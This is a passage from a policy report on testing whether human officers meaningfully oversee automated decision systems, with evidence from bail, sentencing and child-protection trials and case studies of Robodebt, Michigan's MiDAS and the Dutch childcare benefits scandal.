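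The tests also take time away from real applicants. At 12 minutes each, 60 files use two officer-days, which the office has to include in its caseload. In child protection or policing, even a short delay could put somebody in danger, and a planted report could send staff to a stranger's door. Exercises away from live work are safer in these fields, although officers will know they are being tested.

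Managers should tell officers beforehand that tests take place and how the results will be used. If officers expect to be punished for missing an error, they will look for signs of a test file instead of reading the applications.

### Cheaper signs, and how they mislead

Four other measures use information that the office already has. None shows directly whether officers catch errors, but they can indicate where to look.

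The software can record how long an officer spent on each file and which documents they opened. If an officer approved a refusal after 40 seconds without opening the payslips, they did not check the payslips. A long time on a file proves much less, because the officer may have left it open during a coffee break. If managers set a minimum time, officers can simply wait before clicking. The share of refusals in which the officer opened the relevant documents is more informative than the average time and harder to fake.

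Differences between officers' override rates are informative if the software allocates files at random. Each officer at the heating office reads about 840 files in 28 days. At an override rate of 2%, an officer would override about 17 of them, and the number would usually fall between 9 and 25 by chance. An officer with two overrides and another with 45 are therefore working differently. The figures do not show which of them is right, and the second may be the only officer who reads the attachments. An experienced colleague can find out by deciding a sample of both officers' files again. Similar rates do not show that officers are still deciding, because all 12 may be approving everything.

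Written reasons can show whether an officer engaged with the applicant's circumstances. A senior colleague can read 50 of them and check whether each mentions a fact from the file, applies the right rule and answers what the applicant said. Another test is to give the colleague one reason and two similar files, and ask which file it belongs to. If the colleague does no better than guessing, the reasons are too general. But officers can write a convincing reason after deciding on a hunch, or have a language model write one.

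Appeals reveal errors the office didn't know about, but they come from a small and unrepresentative group. Suppose an office refuses 2,000 people a grant, 100 of them appeal, and 40 succeed. The office knows that at least 2% of the refusals were wrong, but it can't assume that the 1,900 unappealed refusals were right, or that 40% of them were wrong. It can learn more by asking why each appeal succeeded. If an appeal succeeded because of a payslip that was already in the file, the officer missed it. But if the applicant first sent the payslip with the appeal, the officer may have done nothing wrong.

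### Putting the indicators together

Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should define performance indicators for oversight, such as error detection rate and override frequency, and report them regularly to management. The checklist also covers whether the organisation measures how oversight affects the quality of decisions. The heating office could obtain the main figures as follows.

| Indicator in the checklist | Source at the heating office |
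|---|---|
| Error detection rate | Seeded cases and the re-decided sample |
| Override frequency | The log of overrides, with reasons |
| Agreement between operators | Files that two officers decide separately |
| Performance without the system | Each officer's regular day of manual decisions |
| Reaction time | Time from opening a file to deciding it |
| Response to planted anomalies | Accuracy and speed on seeded cases |

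The checklist does not set target values, which should depend on how much harm a wrong decision does. The ICO expects organisations to document their target accuracy and the error they will tolerate. It is better to set these limits before the first test, because managers who already know the result may be tempted to choose limits it meets.

### When to retrain, redesign or suspend

Retraining makes sense when officers open the right documents, have enough time and still miss a particular kind of error. For example, if they find most planted errors but overlook wages counted in the wrong month, practice files about wages should help. The office can then plant new files with that error to see whether the training worked. If only one officer has the problem, the office should also re-examine that officer's recent decisions.

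If officers miss most kinds of error and, according to the logs, rarely open the documents, more training is unlikely to help. The office needs to change the caseload, the targets or the screen. If officers keep correcting the same fault, the system itself needs a redesign. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should stay out of production until the organisation has dealt with the risks.

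An office deciding whether to suspend a system should consider both the system's error rate and the officers' detection rate. At the heating office, 8% of the outputs that officers read are wrong, and officers miss 75% of these errors, so about 6% of the files end in a wrong decision, not counting any errors that officers add. Suppose the office had set a limit of 2% for wrong decisions. Even if the true detection rate were 37%, the top of the interval, about 5% of decisions would be wrong. The office would therefore have no reason to wait for a larger test before it stopped using the system's recommendations on these files.

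If only 0.5% of outputs were wrong, the same detection rate would leave fewer than 0.4% of decisions wrong. That is well within the limit, so the office would not need to suspend the system for inaccuracy. But it would have trouble showing that officers who miss three in four errors are really deciding, so it should treat the process as automated and check whether the law allows that.

The office also needs a plan for working without the system. The ICO suggests having a fallback and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the fault. At 20 minutes per manual decision, the 12 officers can handle 216 files a day, so 144 of the usual 360 would wait unless the office brought in more staff.

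Before restarting, the office should repeat the seeded test with new files, since officers may remember the old ones and the corrected system may make different mistakes. If engineers have halved the share of wrong outputs to 4%, officers must catch at least half of the errors to stay within the 2% limit. Catching 40 of 60 seeded errors would be enough, because the 95% interval for the catch rate would be about 54% to 77%.

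## Testing whether review improves decisions

If officers catch most of the system's wrong outputs, that is good evidence that they are still making the decisions. It does not show whether those decisions are better than the ones officers or the system would make alone. Finding out requires comparing all three arrangements on the same kind of case.

### Officer alone, system alone, and both together

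People and software have different strengths, so it seems natural to combine them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges who receive risk scores. A judge can consider things that nobody recorded as data, such as signs of remorse, but may also be tired or react to irrelevant cues. A scoring tool uses only the recorded facts, but it combines them the same way every time.

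Review improves accuracy only if the officer and the system together do better than either would alone. If the pair does better than the officer but worse than the system, the officer is making the system's decisions worse. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for cases where the pair outperforms both, and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight.

Counting errors is not enough, because some do more harm than others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give each kind of error a weight. For a housing allowance, the calculation could be:

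harm = wrongful grants + *k* × wrongful refusals

If the agency considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful grant, *k* is 5. An arrangement with 300 wrongful grants and 100 wrongful refusals then scores 800. One with 500 wrongful grants and 50 wrongful refusals scores 750, so it is better despite making 150 more errors.

The agency also has to compare errors between groups and check whether somebody considered what each person said about their circumstances. An outcome can be correct even if nobody read Duarte's note, so for this second check the agency has to read the reasons for decisions as well as count the results.

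### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Most of the field evidence comes from American courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and whether to require money bail. Risk scores estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again.

If a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and police later rearrest 140 of them, the rearrest rate among those released is 20%, but nobody can observe what the other 300 would have done. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. The rate for the jailed defendants, had they been released, could have been very different, because the judge may have jailed them for reasons missing from the data, such as a threat made in court. Benefits agencies face the same problem when they investigate only claims with high risk scores, because they learn nothing about errors in the rest.

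A judge's decision may also serve purposes other than prediction. In sentencing, judges consider what punishment the crime deserves, so a judge who gives a high-risk offender a short sentence has not necessarily misjudged the risk.

Researchers can work around the missing outcomes by using differences in how strict judges are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of a court that assigned cases to judges at random. Defendants released by lenient judges gave some indication of how similar defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, following the researchers' algorithm could have reduced crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The simulations compared judges alone with an algorithm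 alone, but a judge who sees a score may still ignore it.

### Kentucky: the same scores, with a recommendation added

Kentucky judges were already receiving risk scores when the state also began recommending, in June 2011, that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no such recommendation for high-risk defendants. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared how decisions changed for the two groups between 2011 and 2013.

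The recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half. The scores had not changed, so judges had no new information about defendants' risk. Albright suggests that judges released more defendants because, if one committed a violent crime, a judge who had followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature.

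According to The Intercept (2020), Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same reform found that release without bail initially rose by 13 points, but that more than half of the gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson attributed the decline to judges "going back to their prior ways".

The recommendation also widened a racial gap. Black defendants gained less from it than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges could choose whether to follow it, and those in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to do so.

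### Virginia: a tool that judges often overruled

In 2003 Virginia introduced a sentencing risk tool intended to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but detected no reduction in imprisonment or improvement in public safety.

Judges overrode 57% of recommendations to divert an offender from prison, but only 27% of recommendations against it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the offender's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when judges would depart from the tool. Black offenders received longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which may reflect bias. Other departures were lenient, and some may have been deliberate, because a judge can have good reasons for mercy unrelated to risk. Here too, the tool's influence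 declined over time.

In a simulation, judges who always followed the tool would have imposed shorter sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumed that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released offenders with the same score, so it did not solve the selective labels problem.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provided a more reliable comparison. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that uses nine factors covering age and criminal history. Its scores lead to a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. The judge received the recommendation in a randomly selected half of hearings. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, and the counts below come from their 2024 preprint.

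| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the tool's | 659 (70%) | 716 (76%) |
| Only the tool favoured cash bail | 195 (21%) | 162 (17%) |
| Only the judge favoured cash bail | 89 (9%) | 70 (7%) |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen them and 76% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendations therefore raised agreement by about six points, but an agency that knew only the 76% figure might conclude that the tool largely determined the outcome. Much of VioGén's 95% agreement could also have occurred without the tool, but the Spanish police had no comparison group to test this.

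Randomisation also helps with the missing outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. On average, both groups contain the same number of people, *N*, who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If the judge releases 600 of these people without bail in the group with no recommendation and 620 in the group with one, then *N* − 600 people in the first group and *N* − 620 in the second have to post bail needlessly. The difference is 20 people, whatever *N* is. The court can count the 600 and the 620 because it observes everyone who was released and stayed out of trouble.

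In the real trial, the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The tool never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how well it would have done, but that range was narrow enough to show that it would have required needless cash bail more often than the judge did. The judge was clearly preferable if a needless cash bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as releasing somebody who was then rearrested. At lower weights, neither was clearly better. Llama 3, a language model far weaker than newer ones, also did worse than the judge.

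These results are interim and concern a single judge, as *Better Together?* points out. An earlier analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It found signs that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with higher-risk men, but no substantial change in racial differences.

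### Later results, and a trial with a clear benefit

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found across the studies they reviewed that risk tools had at most modest effects on judges. The judges showed no sign of relying on the tools too much, unlike the students and pilots in the automation experiments. Judges are used to deciding alone, and many have years of experience without a tool.

In a study of 62 judges, Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that a minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, which an average for all judges would have hidden. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

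RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* compares judges who often follow a tool's recommendations with those who rarely do. The judges who often followed the tool released more than three times as many defendants, with no difference in reoffending. Their detention decisions also showed smaller racial gaps. But the two groups of judges may differ in other ways, so making a reluctant judge follow the tool might not have the same effect.

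The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills randomised whether teams of social workers could see a risk score when they chose which reports to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 cases and about 170 workers. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for children's injuries by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Using hospital records also avoided part of the selective labels problem, because the records covered children whether or not anyone had investigated their families.

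The workers' notes suggest that the score led them to think more about how the new report fitted the family's history. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if decisions had followed the score alone, and found that the workers with the tool probably did better. They had to model this comparison because the county could not legally automate the decision. Differences in harm between groups appeared to shrink, but not by a statistically significant amount.

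The Dane County judge saw a recommendation, while the child-protection teams saw only a score, discussed each case together and, because staff were limited, had to choose which families to visit. Any of these differences might explain why one trial found a benefit and the other did not, but neither trial was designed to separate their effects.

### Evidence from hiring, lending and the laboratory

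Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combinations also tended to gain when people alone did better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI did better.

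This is a problem for public bodies, because officers mostly choose between options, and agencies often buy a system because they believe it is more accurate than their officers. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about today's language models. If the pattern holds and newer systems outperform people more often, combining the two would lead to losses more often. But most of these experiments did not involve an officer who could consult a case file, make phone calls and had a legal duty to consider what the claimant says.

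In the European Commission's 2025 Joint Research Centre experiment with hiring and lending professionals, oversight did not prevent discrimination, and participants tended to put their employer's interests first. These results may not apply to benefits offices, because a loan officer is supposed to protect the bank's money, while a benefits officer is supposed to apply the law impartially. But a benefits officer whose managers care mainly about reducing spending may behave much like the loan officer.

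Less experienced people can also make a system's estimates worse. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Sele and Chugunova describe asking 292 students at a Swiss technical university to predict other people's scores in a mathematics test from short profiles. The students could receive an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. Those who could adjust the estimate were more willing to use the model and more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments reduced accuracy.

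### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green uses findings like these to argue that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. The argument has five steps:

1. Governments may use an algorithm in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees it.
2. This protects the public only if the person can recognise and correct poor outputs.
3. Most research finds that people do this unreliably. They accept wrong outputs and override correct ones, and explanations do not solve the problem.
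4. The requirement therefore makes a flawed system look safe enough to use, when the agency ought to improve it or abandon it.
5. When the system causes harm, blame falls on the person who used it instead of on the leaders who adopted it and the company that sold it.

Green illustrates the fourth step with the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 *Loomis* ruling. The court relied on judges' discretion as the safeguard and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the risk score. But a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and a judge's discretion does not make the score accurate when it does change one.

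A wrongful arrest in Detroit illustrates the fifth. Police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

The third step is the most open to challenge because the child-protection trial, which appeared after Green's article, is a strong counterexample. The fourth and fifth steps do not depend entirely on the third. Green points out that even perfect oversight could help to legitimise a system that should not exist, such as one whose surveillance violates people's rights. Police officers, for example, can correct every false match without anyone asking whether they should be scanning the crowd.

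### Written justification, public approval and built-in distrust

Green would make agencies justify a system in two stages before they use it. In the first, the agency would explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
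|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them | People decide without the algorithm |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them |

If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency also has to show that they can do so. Green suggests testing this first in the laboratory with members of the public, because such tests are quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would do the work. After launch, the agency continues to monitor how the staff use the algorithm.

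In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and needs approval from the public or an elected body. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the council's approval for surveillance technology, which comes after a public discussion of their reports. American federal agencies could follow the procedure they use for new regulations, where they publish a proposal and respond to comments.

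Requiring public approval of a system would put responsibility on the people who choose it. It would also take time, and Green cites precedents for it but no evidence that it screens out bad systems. A council might approve a tool because it saves money, especially if the people it affects have little political influence.

The legal scholar Johann Laux shares these doubts but would keep human overseers. In a 2024 article, Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. Office-holders may be incompetent or badly motivated, so constitutions limit the damage through elections, courts and divided powers. Laux applies six similar principles to oversight of AI: justification, time-limited mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability that includes access to courts, and transparency.

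At Duarte's agency, this could mean that overseers serve fixed terms, that several people decide together whether to restart a system after a fault, and that an outside body can examine their reasons. These measures might catch a careless or biased overseer, but they would not give an officer more time to read a file. Nobody has tested whether oversight based on Laux's design principles produces better decisions.

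An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommended that the Act require randomised trials of human oversight as part of the pre-market checks on high-risk systems. It also recommended that nobody use a system in its tested form if the trials showed that overseers could not prevent its biases. The Act as adopted does not require such trials.

### Which replies to Green have evidence

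Many of the experiments that Green cites used students or online workers, who may be poor stand-ins for trained officers. Some evidence supports this concern. Allegheny's call workers noticed many scores that were too low, and the social workers in *Better Together?* made better decisions with the tool. But Virginia's judges were also experienced, and their overrides left the tool with no detectable benefit. The EDPS also gives an example of radiologists misled by wrong suggestions. Experience seems to help most when staff have information that the system lacks, though no study has isolated that cause.

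Laboratory studies can also overstate people's ability. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that in one well-known experiment, members of the public predicted reoffending about as accurately as a commercial tool, but they learned after each prediction whether they had been right. People did considerably worse in studies without such feedback, and few benefits officers learn what happened to the people they refused.

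Another reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in a legal article also titled *Better together?*, argue that oversight can make a person answerable for a decision and allow for empathy. They give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student and discovers a learning disability. Accuracy rates cannot refute this argument, because it concerns what the state owes to people. But the argument does depend on whether the officer really considers the person's circumstances, which an agency can check. If an officer approves Duarte's refusal without opening her file, she gets neither empathy nor a real decision-maker, even though the officer's name is on the letter.

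Defenders of review can still argue that it would work better if officers had enough time and better screens, and judged each case before seeing the output. Green accepts that asking people for a preliminary decision has improved results in experiments, and says it is an open question how effective human oversight can become. There is much less evidence from public offices. *Better Together?* found that the tool reduced inequalities more in larger teams, but the county had not assigned team size at random, so team size may not explain the difference. An agency that relies on such changes to improve review therefore has to test them on its own staff.

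### A trial before deployment

Duarte's agency could run such a trial on closed files before it lets the system affect any claims. Suppose it chooses 300 files from people with irregular earnings and 1,200 from everyone else. People with irregular earnings account for 4% of claims, so a proportional sample would include too few of them to study.

Experienced officers first establish the right answer for each file. Two of them decide it separately, without the system's output, and a third settles any disagreement. Lawyers check that the officers' guidance matches the statute. Since the evidence is in the file, the officers can judge refused claims as well as granted ones, which avoids the selective labels problem.

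The agency then picks 100 other officers and randomly assigns 50 to work with the system and 50 without it. Each file goes to one officer from each group. Every officer decides 30 files in one working day, with 12 minutes for each. If the agency plans to allow only six minutes per file after launch, it should allow six in the trial so that the conditions match. The system also produces an outcome for all 1,500 files, so the agency can see how the system would do alone. The results might look like this.

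| | Wrong, of 300 with irregular earnings | Wrong, of 1,200 others | Expected errors among 50,000 monthly claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 45 (15%) | 36 (3%) | 1,740 |
| System alone | 120 (40%) | 5 (0.4%) | 1,000 |
| Officer with system | 75 (25%) | 12 (1%) | 980 |

The last column adjusts for the real mix of claims, with 2,000 from irregular earners and 48,000 from everyone else. Adding officers to the system prevents 300 errors a month among irregular earners and causes 280 among everyone else, but the column shows only the net reduction of 20.

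Officers also make more mistakes with the system on claims from irregular earners, getting 25% wrong with it and 15% without it. The agency could hide the output on those claims, which analysts can identify from the payment dates, and show it on the others, reducing the expected errors to 780 a month. Letting the system decide all the other claims alone would reduce them to 500, but the law may not allow automated refusals, and the difference between 12 and 5 errors in 1,200 files could be due to chance.

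The agency should count wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately and give each the weight it chose before the trial. It should compare errors by sex, disability, country of birth and other relevant characteristics, where it may lawfully hold the data. To judge whether officers considered people's circumstances, senior colleagues can read the reasons for 200 refusals, without knowing which officers used the system, and check whether each reason answers what the claimant wrote.

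Deciding the 1,500 files takes 100 officer-days in the trial and about another 100 for the panel, plus the time to settle disagreements. For an agency with 250 officers, that averages less than one day per officer. The analysis also has to allow for each officer deciding 30 files, because one unusually careless officer could otherwise distort the result.

The agency should write down what would count as success before anyone sees the results. A reasonable rule is that officers using the system must cause less weighted harm than either officers or the system alone, and that no group may do worse than it would with officers alone. In the invented results, irregular earners do worse when officers use the system, so under this rule the agency could not introduce it for them.

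Officers know that their decisions on closed files affect no one, so the agency also needs a trial on live claims. For three months, a random half of its officers could work with the system while the others decide as before. Randomising officers is better than randomising claims, because an officer whom the system has repeatedly alerted to missing payslips will start looking for them even in claims decided without it, which would make the system's effect harder to measure. The agency can judge both groups by having experienced colleagues decide a random sample of their claims again.

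In Kentucky, a trial lasting only a few months would have missed the decline that followed. The agency could therefore keep one small team working without the system, rotate its members every few months, and repeat the comparison each year.

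## Tracing the effects on the public and putting errors right

However well an agency tests its officers and software, some wrong decisions will reach people. One person may lose a month's rent money, and another may spend years disputing a debt. The agency then has to correct the decision, make up for the harm and find everyone else affected by the same error.

### What the public needs from a decision

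People need decisions that are lawful, correct and consistent across similar cases. They also need them in time, at a reasonable cost, and from someone accountable for them. Review that is weak, slow or a mere formality can damage all of this.

| What the public needs | If nobody really checks | If checking is slow or nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful and correct decisions | One fault repeats across the caseload | An officer's name makes a wrong decision look checked |
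| Equal treatment | People whose lives fit the data badly get most of the errors | People who know how to complain get help first |
| Speed | Wrong refusals go out overnight and take months to reverse | People who plainly qualify have to wait |
| Reasonable cost | Refunds, compensation and court cases | Salaries for officers who catch few errors |
| An answerable decision-maker | No official can explain the result | The officer who signed had no real chance to change it |

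In 2016, Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed and used an algorithm instead, which left no decision-maker to answer for the assessments. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how the system reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted they did not know how the system worked. They and their partners had missed errors that the residents' lawyers found, and often lacked the expertise to find them.

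The harm from slow review is easier to overlook. Suppose Duarte's agency has officers read all 50,000 monthly claims, which delays each decision by ten days. The 48,000 people with regular earnings wait a combined 480,000 days, and officers correct at most 200 errors in their claims. That is at least 2,400 days of waiting for each error corrected. The 2,000 people with irregular earnings wait a combined 20,000 days, and officers correct 800 errors, or one for every 25 days of waiting. A ten-day wait can mean missed rent, so the agency has good reason to review the claims of people with irregular earnings and let the other group's grants go out at once.

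### How Robodebt turned a year's wages into a debt

Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on what the person earns in each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink payment service, looked for overpayments by spreading a person's yearly wages from tax records evenly across the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the department assumed it had overpaid them.

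Deanna Amato worked full time in a Melbourne café until February 2012, then became a student and worked there casually. She received Austudy, a benefit for students aged 25 or over, from April to June. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) from her case sets out how DHS calculated her debt.

| Step | Australian dollars |
|---|---|
| Wages from 1 July 2011 to 30 June 2012 | 24,811.00 |
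| Divided by 366 days | 67.79 a day |
| Multiplied by 14 days | 949.05 a fortnight |
| Alleged overpayment, 21 March to 26 June 2012 | 2,924.28 |
| Penalty | 291.10 |
| Total demand | 3,215.38 |
| Overpayment according to her employer's and bank's records | 1.48 |

Averaging spread an Austudy recipient's full-time wages from 2011 into the months when she was studying. Her lawyers, Browne and Brumby-Rendell, write in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) that this overstated her fortnightly income for those months almost fourfold. The Department of Human Services also included a fortnight for which it had paid her nothing. The alleged overpayment was therefore larger than the $2,882.20 of Austudy she had received for the whole period.

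The method works only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim these benefits often have casual or unstable jobs. DHS had compared wages with tax records for years, but it had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate the case.

### Which human checks DHS removed

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview from the public inquiry into the scheme, which compares it with the earlier procedure.

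| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 20,000 reviews a year | 20,000 letters a week from September 2016 |
| A mismatch in income | An officer checked the file | A debt followed unless the person explained the mismatch |
| Missing pay details | The officer required them from the employer | The person had to find them |
| Contact | The officer got in touch with the person | A letter sent the person to a website |
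| Period | One year at a time | Several past years |

DHS needed to handle most cases online, with little or no work by officers, to achieve the savings it had predicted. It deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would reply online. The website worked so badly that DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

By the time DHS reached Amato's file, the revised scheme had put officers back into the process. On 27 February 2018, an officer ran the averaging calculation and telephoned her three minutes later, but she did not answer. An officer left a second message the next morning. Fifty-three minutes after that, an officer ticked boxes to confirm that they had checked her records, entered her yearly wages into a calculator and raised the debt.

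The officers appear to have followed their manual. Under it, they had to treat the average as accurate enough if they could not reach the person, and they could not use the income she had originally reported unless they verified it in conversation with her. Her reports were the best evidence on file that her earnings had varied, so more time with the file would have made little difference under these instructions.

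### How the burden of proof moved to the claimant

Before Robodebt, if somebody did not reply, Centrelink could ask their employer or bank for the figures. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the DHS website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people didn't want to tell a former boss that they had claimed benefits.

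Many people never received the letter. Only about 40% of people made contact during the 2015 pilots, so DHS could have expected averaging to produce debts for most of the others. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. Some had logged in and confirmed their yearly wages, but DHS had not warned them that it would spread the total across the year.

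The Department of Human Services (DHS) wrote to Amato at an address she had left in 2014. In September 2018 it took her whole tax refund, 1,709.87 dollars, and she learned why from her accountant the following January. After she went to court, DHS used its legal powers to ask her employer for pay records, and the employer replied within a week. About 18 months after raising the debt, DHS cancelled it and returned her money. A request to her employer before the debt was raised could have prevented it.

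### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the policy department while the two departments were preparing the proposal, and that another had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. The commission did not send either case to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people.

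The Ombudsman's 2017 report accepted that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited it against their critics. Meanwhile, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal were cancelling debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned. DHS followed each ruling for the person who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's wages. It did not challenge the rulings, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, other claimants could not easily learn of them.

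Outside lawyers advised in a 2018 draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised, and nobody acted on it. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General confirmed the problem and shortly before the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid.

### Refunds, compensation and unfinished reforms

According to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. Some people also suffered harm that a refund could not repair. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records accounts from claimants and their families of severe anxiety, hardship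 and suicide.

A first settlement in 2021 added 112 million dollars, including legal costs. Documents from the Royal Commission later supported a stronger claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, Justice Beach approved a second settlement of up to 548.5 million dollars. The two settlements total up to 660.5 million dollars, on top of the refunds. The government had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years.

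Under the new robodebt class action settlement, only people who registered by May 2026 can receive payments. Those who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed 1,750 dollars without proving any further loss. Others with an unlawful debt can receive 1,000 dollars if they show that it caused them loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which also covers psychiatric illness. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed ones should start in mid-2028.

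The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body with the power to audit them. The government accepted all the recommendations, fully or in principle. It has changed its budget procedures and its rules for dealing with the Ombudsman, but the legal framework still does not exist. In July, Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that the Attorney-General would lead work on one.

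On 7 September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

Until a general law exists, the rules vary between statutes. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, some with safeguards and some without. In June, Santow and Sacher (2026) criticised a disability insurance bill for allowing such decisions with very few safeguards. Official drafting advice has partially improved the situation by now requiring express authority in legislation before a system can make an administrative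 decision (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, 2026).

### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, software that compared claims with employers' records and issued fraud accusations. In some cases it spread a person's wages for a quarter evenly across its weeks, much as Robodebt spread a year's wages across fortnights.

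When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent a questionnaire to the person's online account. Someone who had found work and stopped claiming benefits had little reason to check it, but missing the deadline to reply could lead to an automatic finding of fraud. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

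The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. In an early part of that review, which covered about 22,000 automatic findings, it found an error rate of 93%.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85%, or about 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44%, or about 9,900 |

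The second group had a much lower error rate, but the agency had not assigned cases at random, so staff may have received cases in which fraud was more likely. Even with staff involved, more than four in ten accusations were false. An accusation of fraud requires evidence of what the person knew and intended, which neither a mismatch in wages nor an unanswered questionnaire provides.

The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about 21 million US dollars. It settled a federal lawsuit in 2017. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of the state constitution, and the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars to settle their class action.

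### What Dutch officials saw in flagged files

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration began using a model in 2013 to score applications for the risk of error, and a foreign nationality could raise the score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials received no information about why the model had given a high score.

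An official therefore knew a file was suspicious but not what to look for. Officials usually asked the parents for more evidence, and the administration could stop their payments in the meantime. If officials found a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, parents might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. The administrative courts supported that strict reading of the law until 2019, so the model was only one cause of the harm. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

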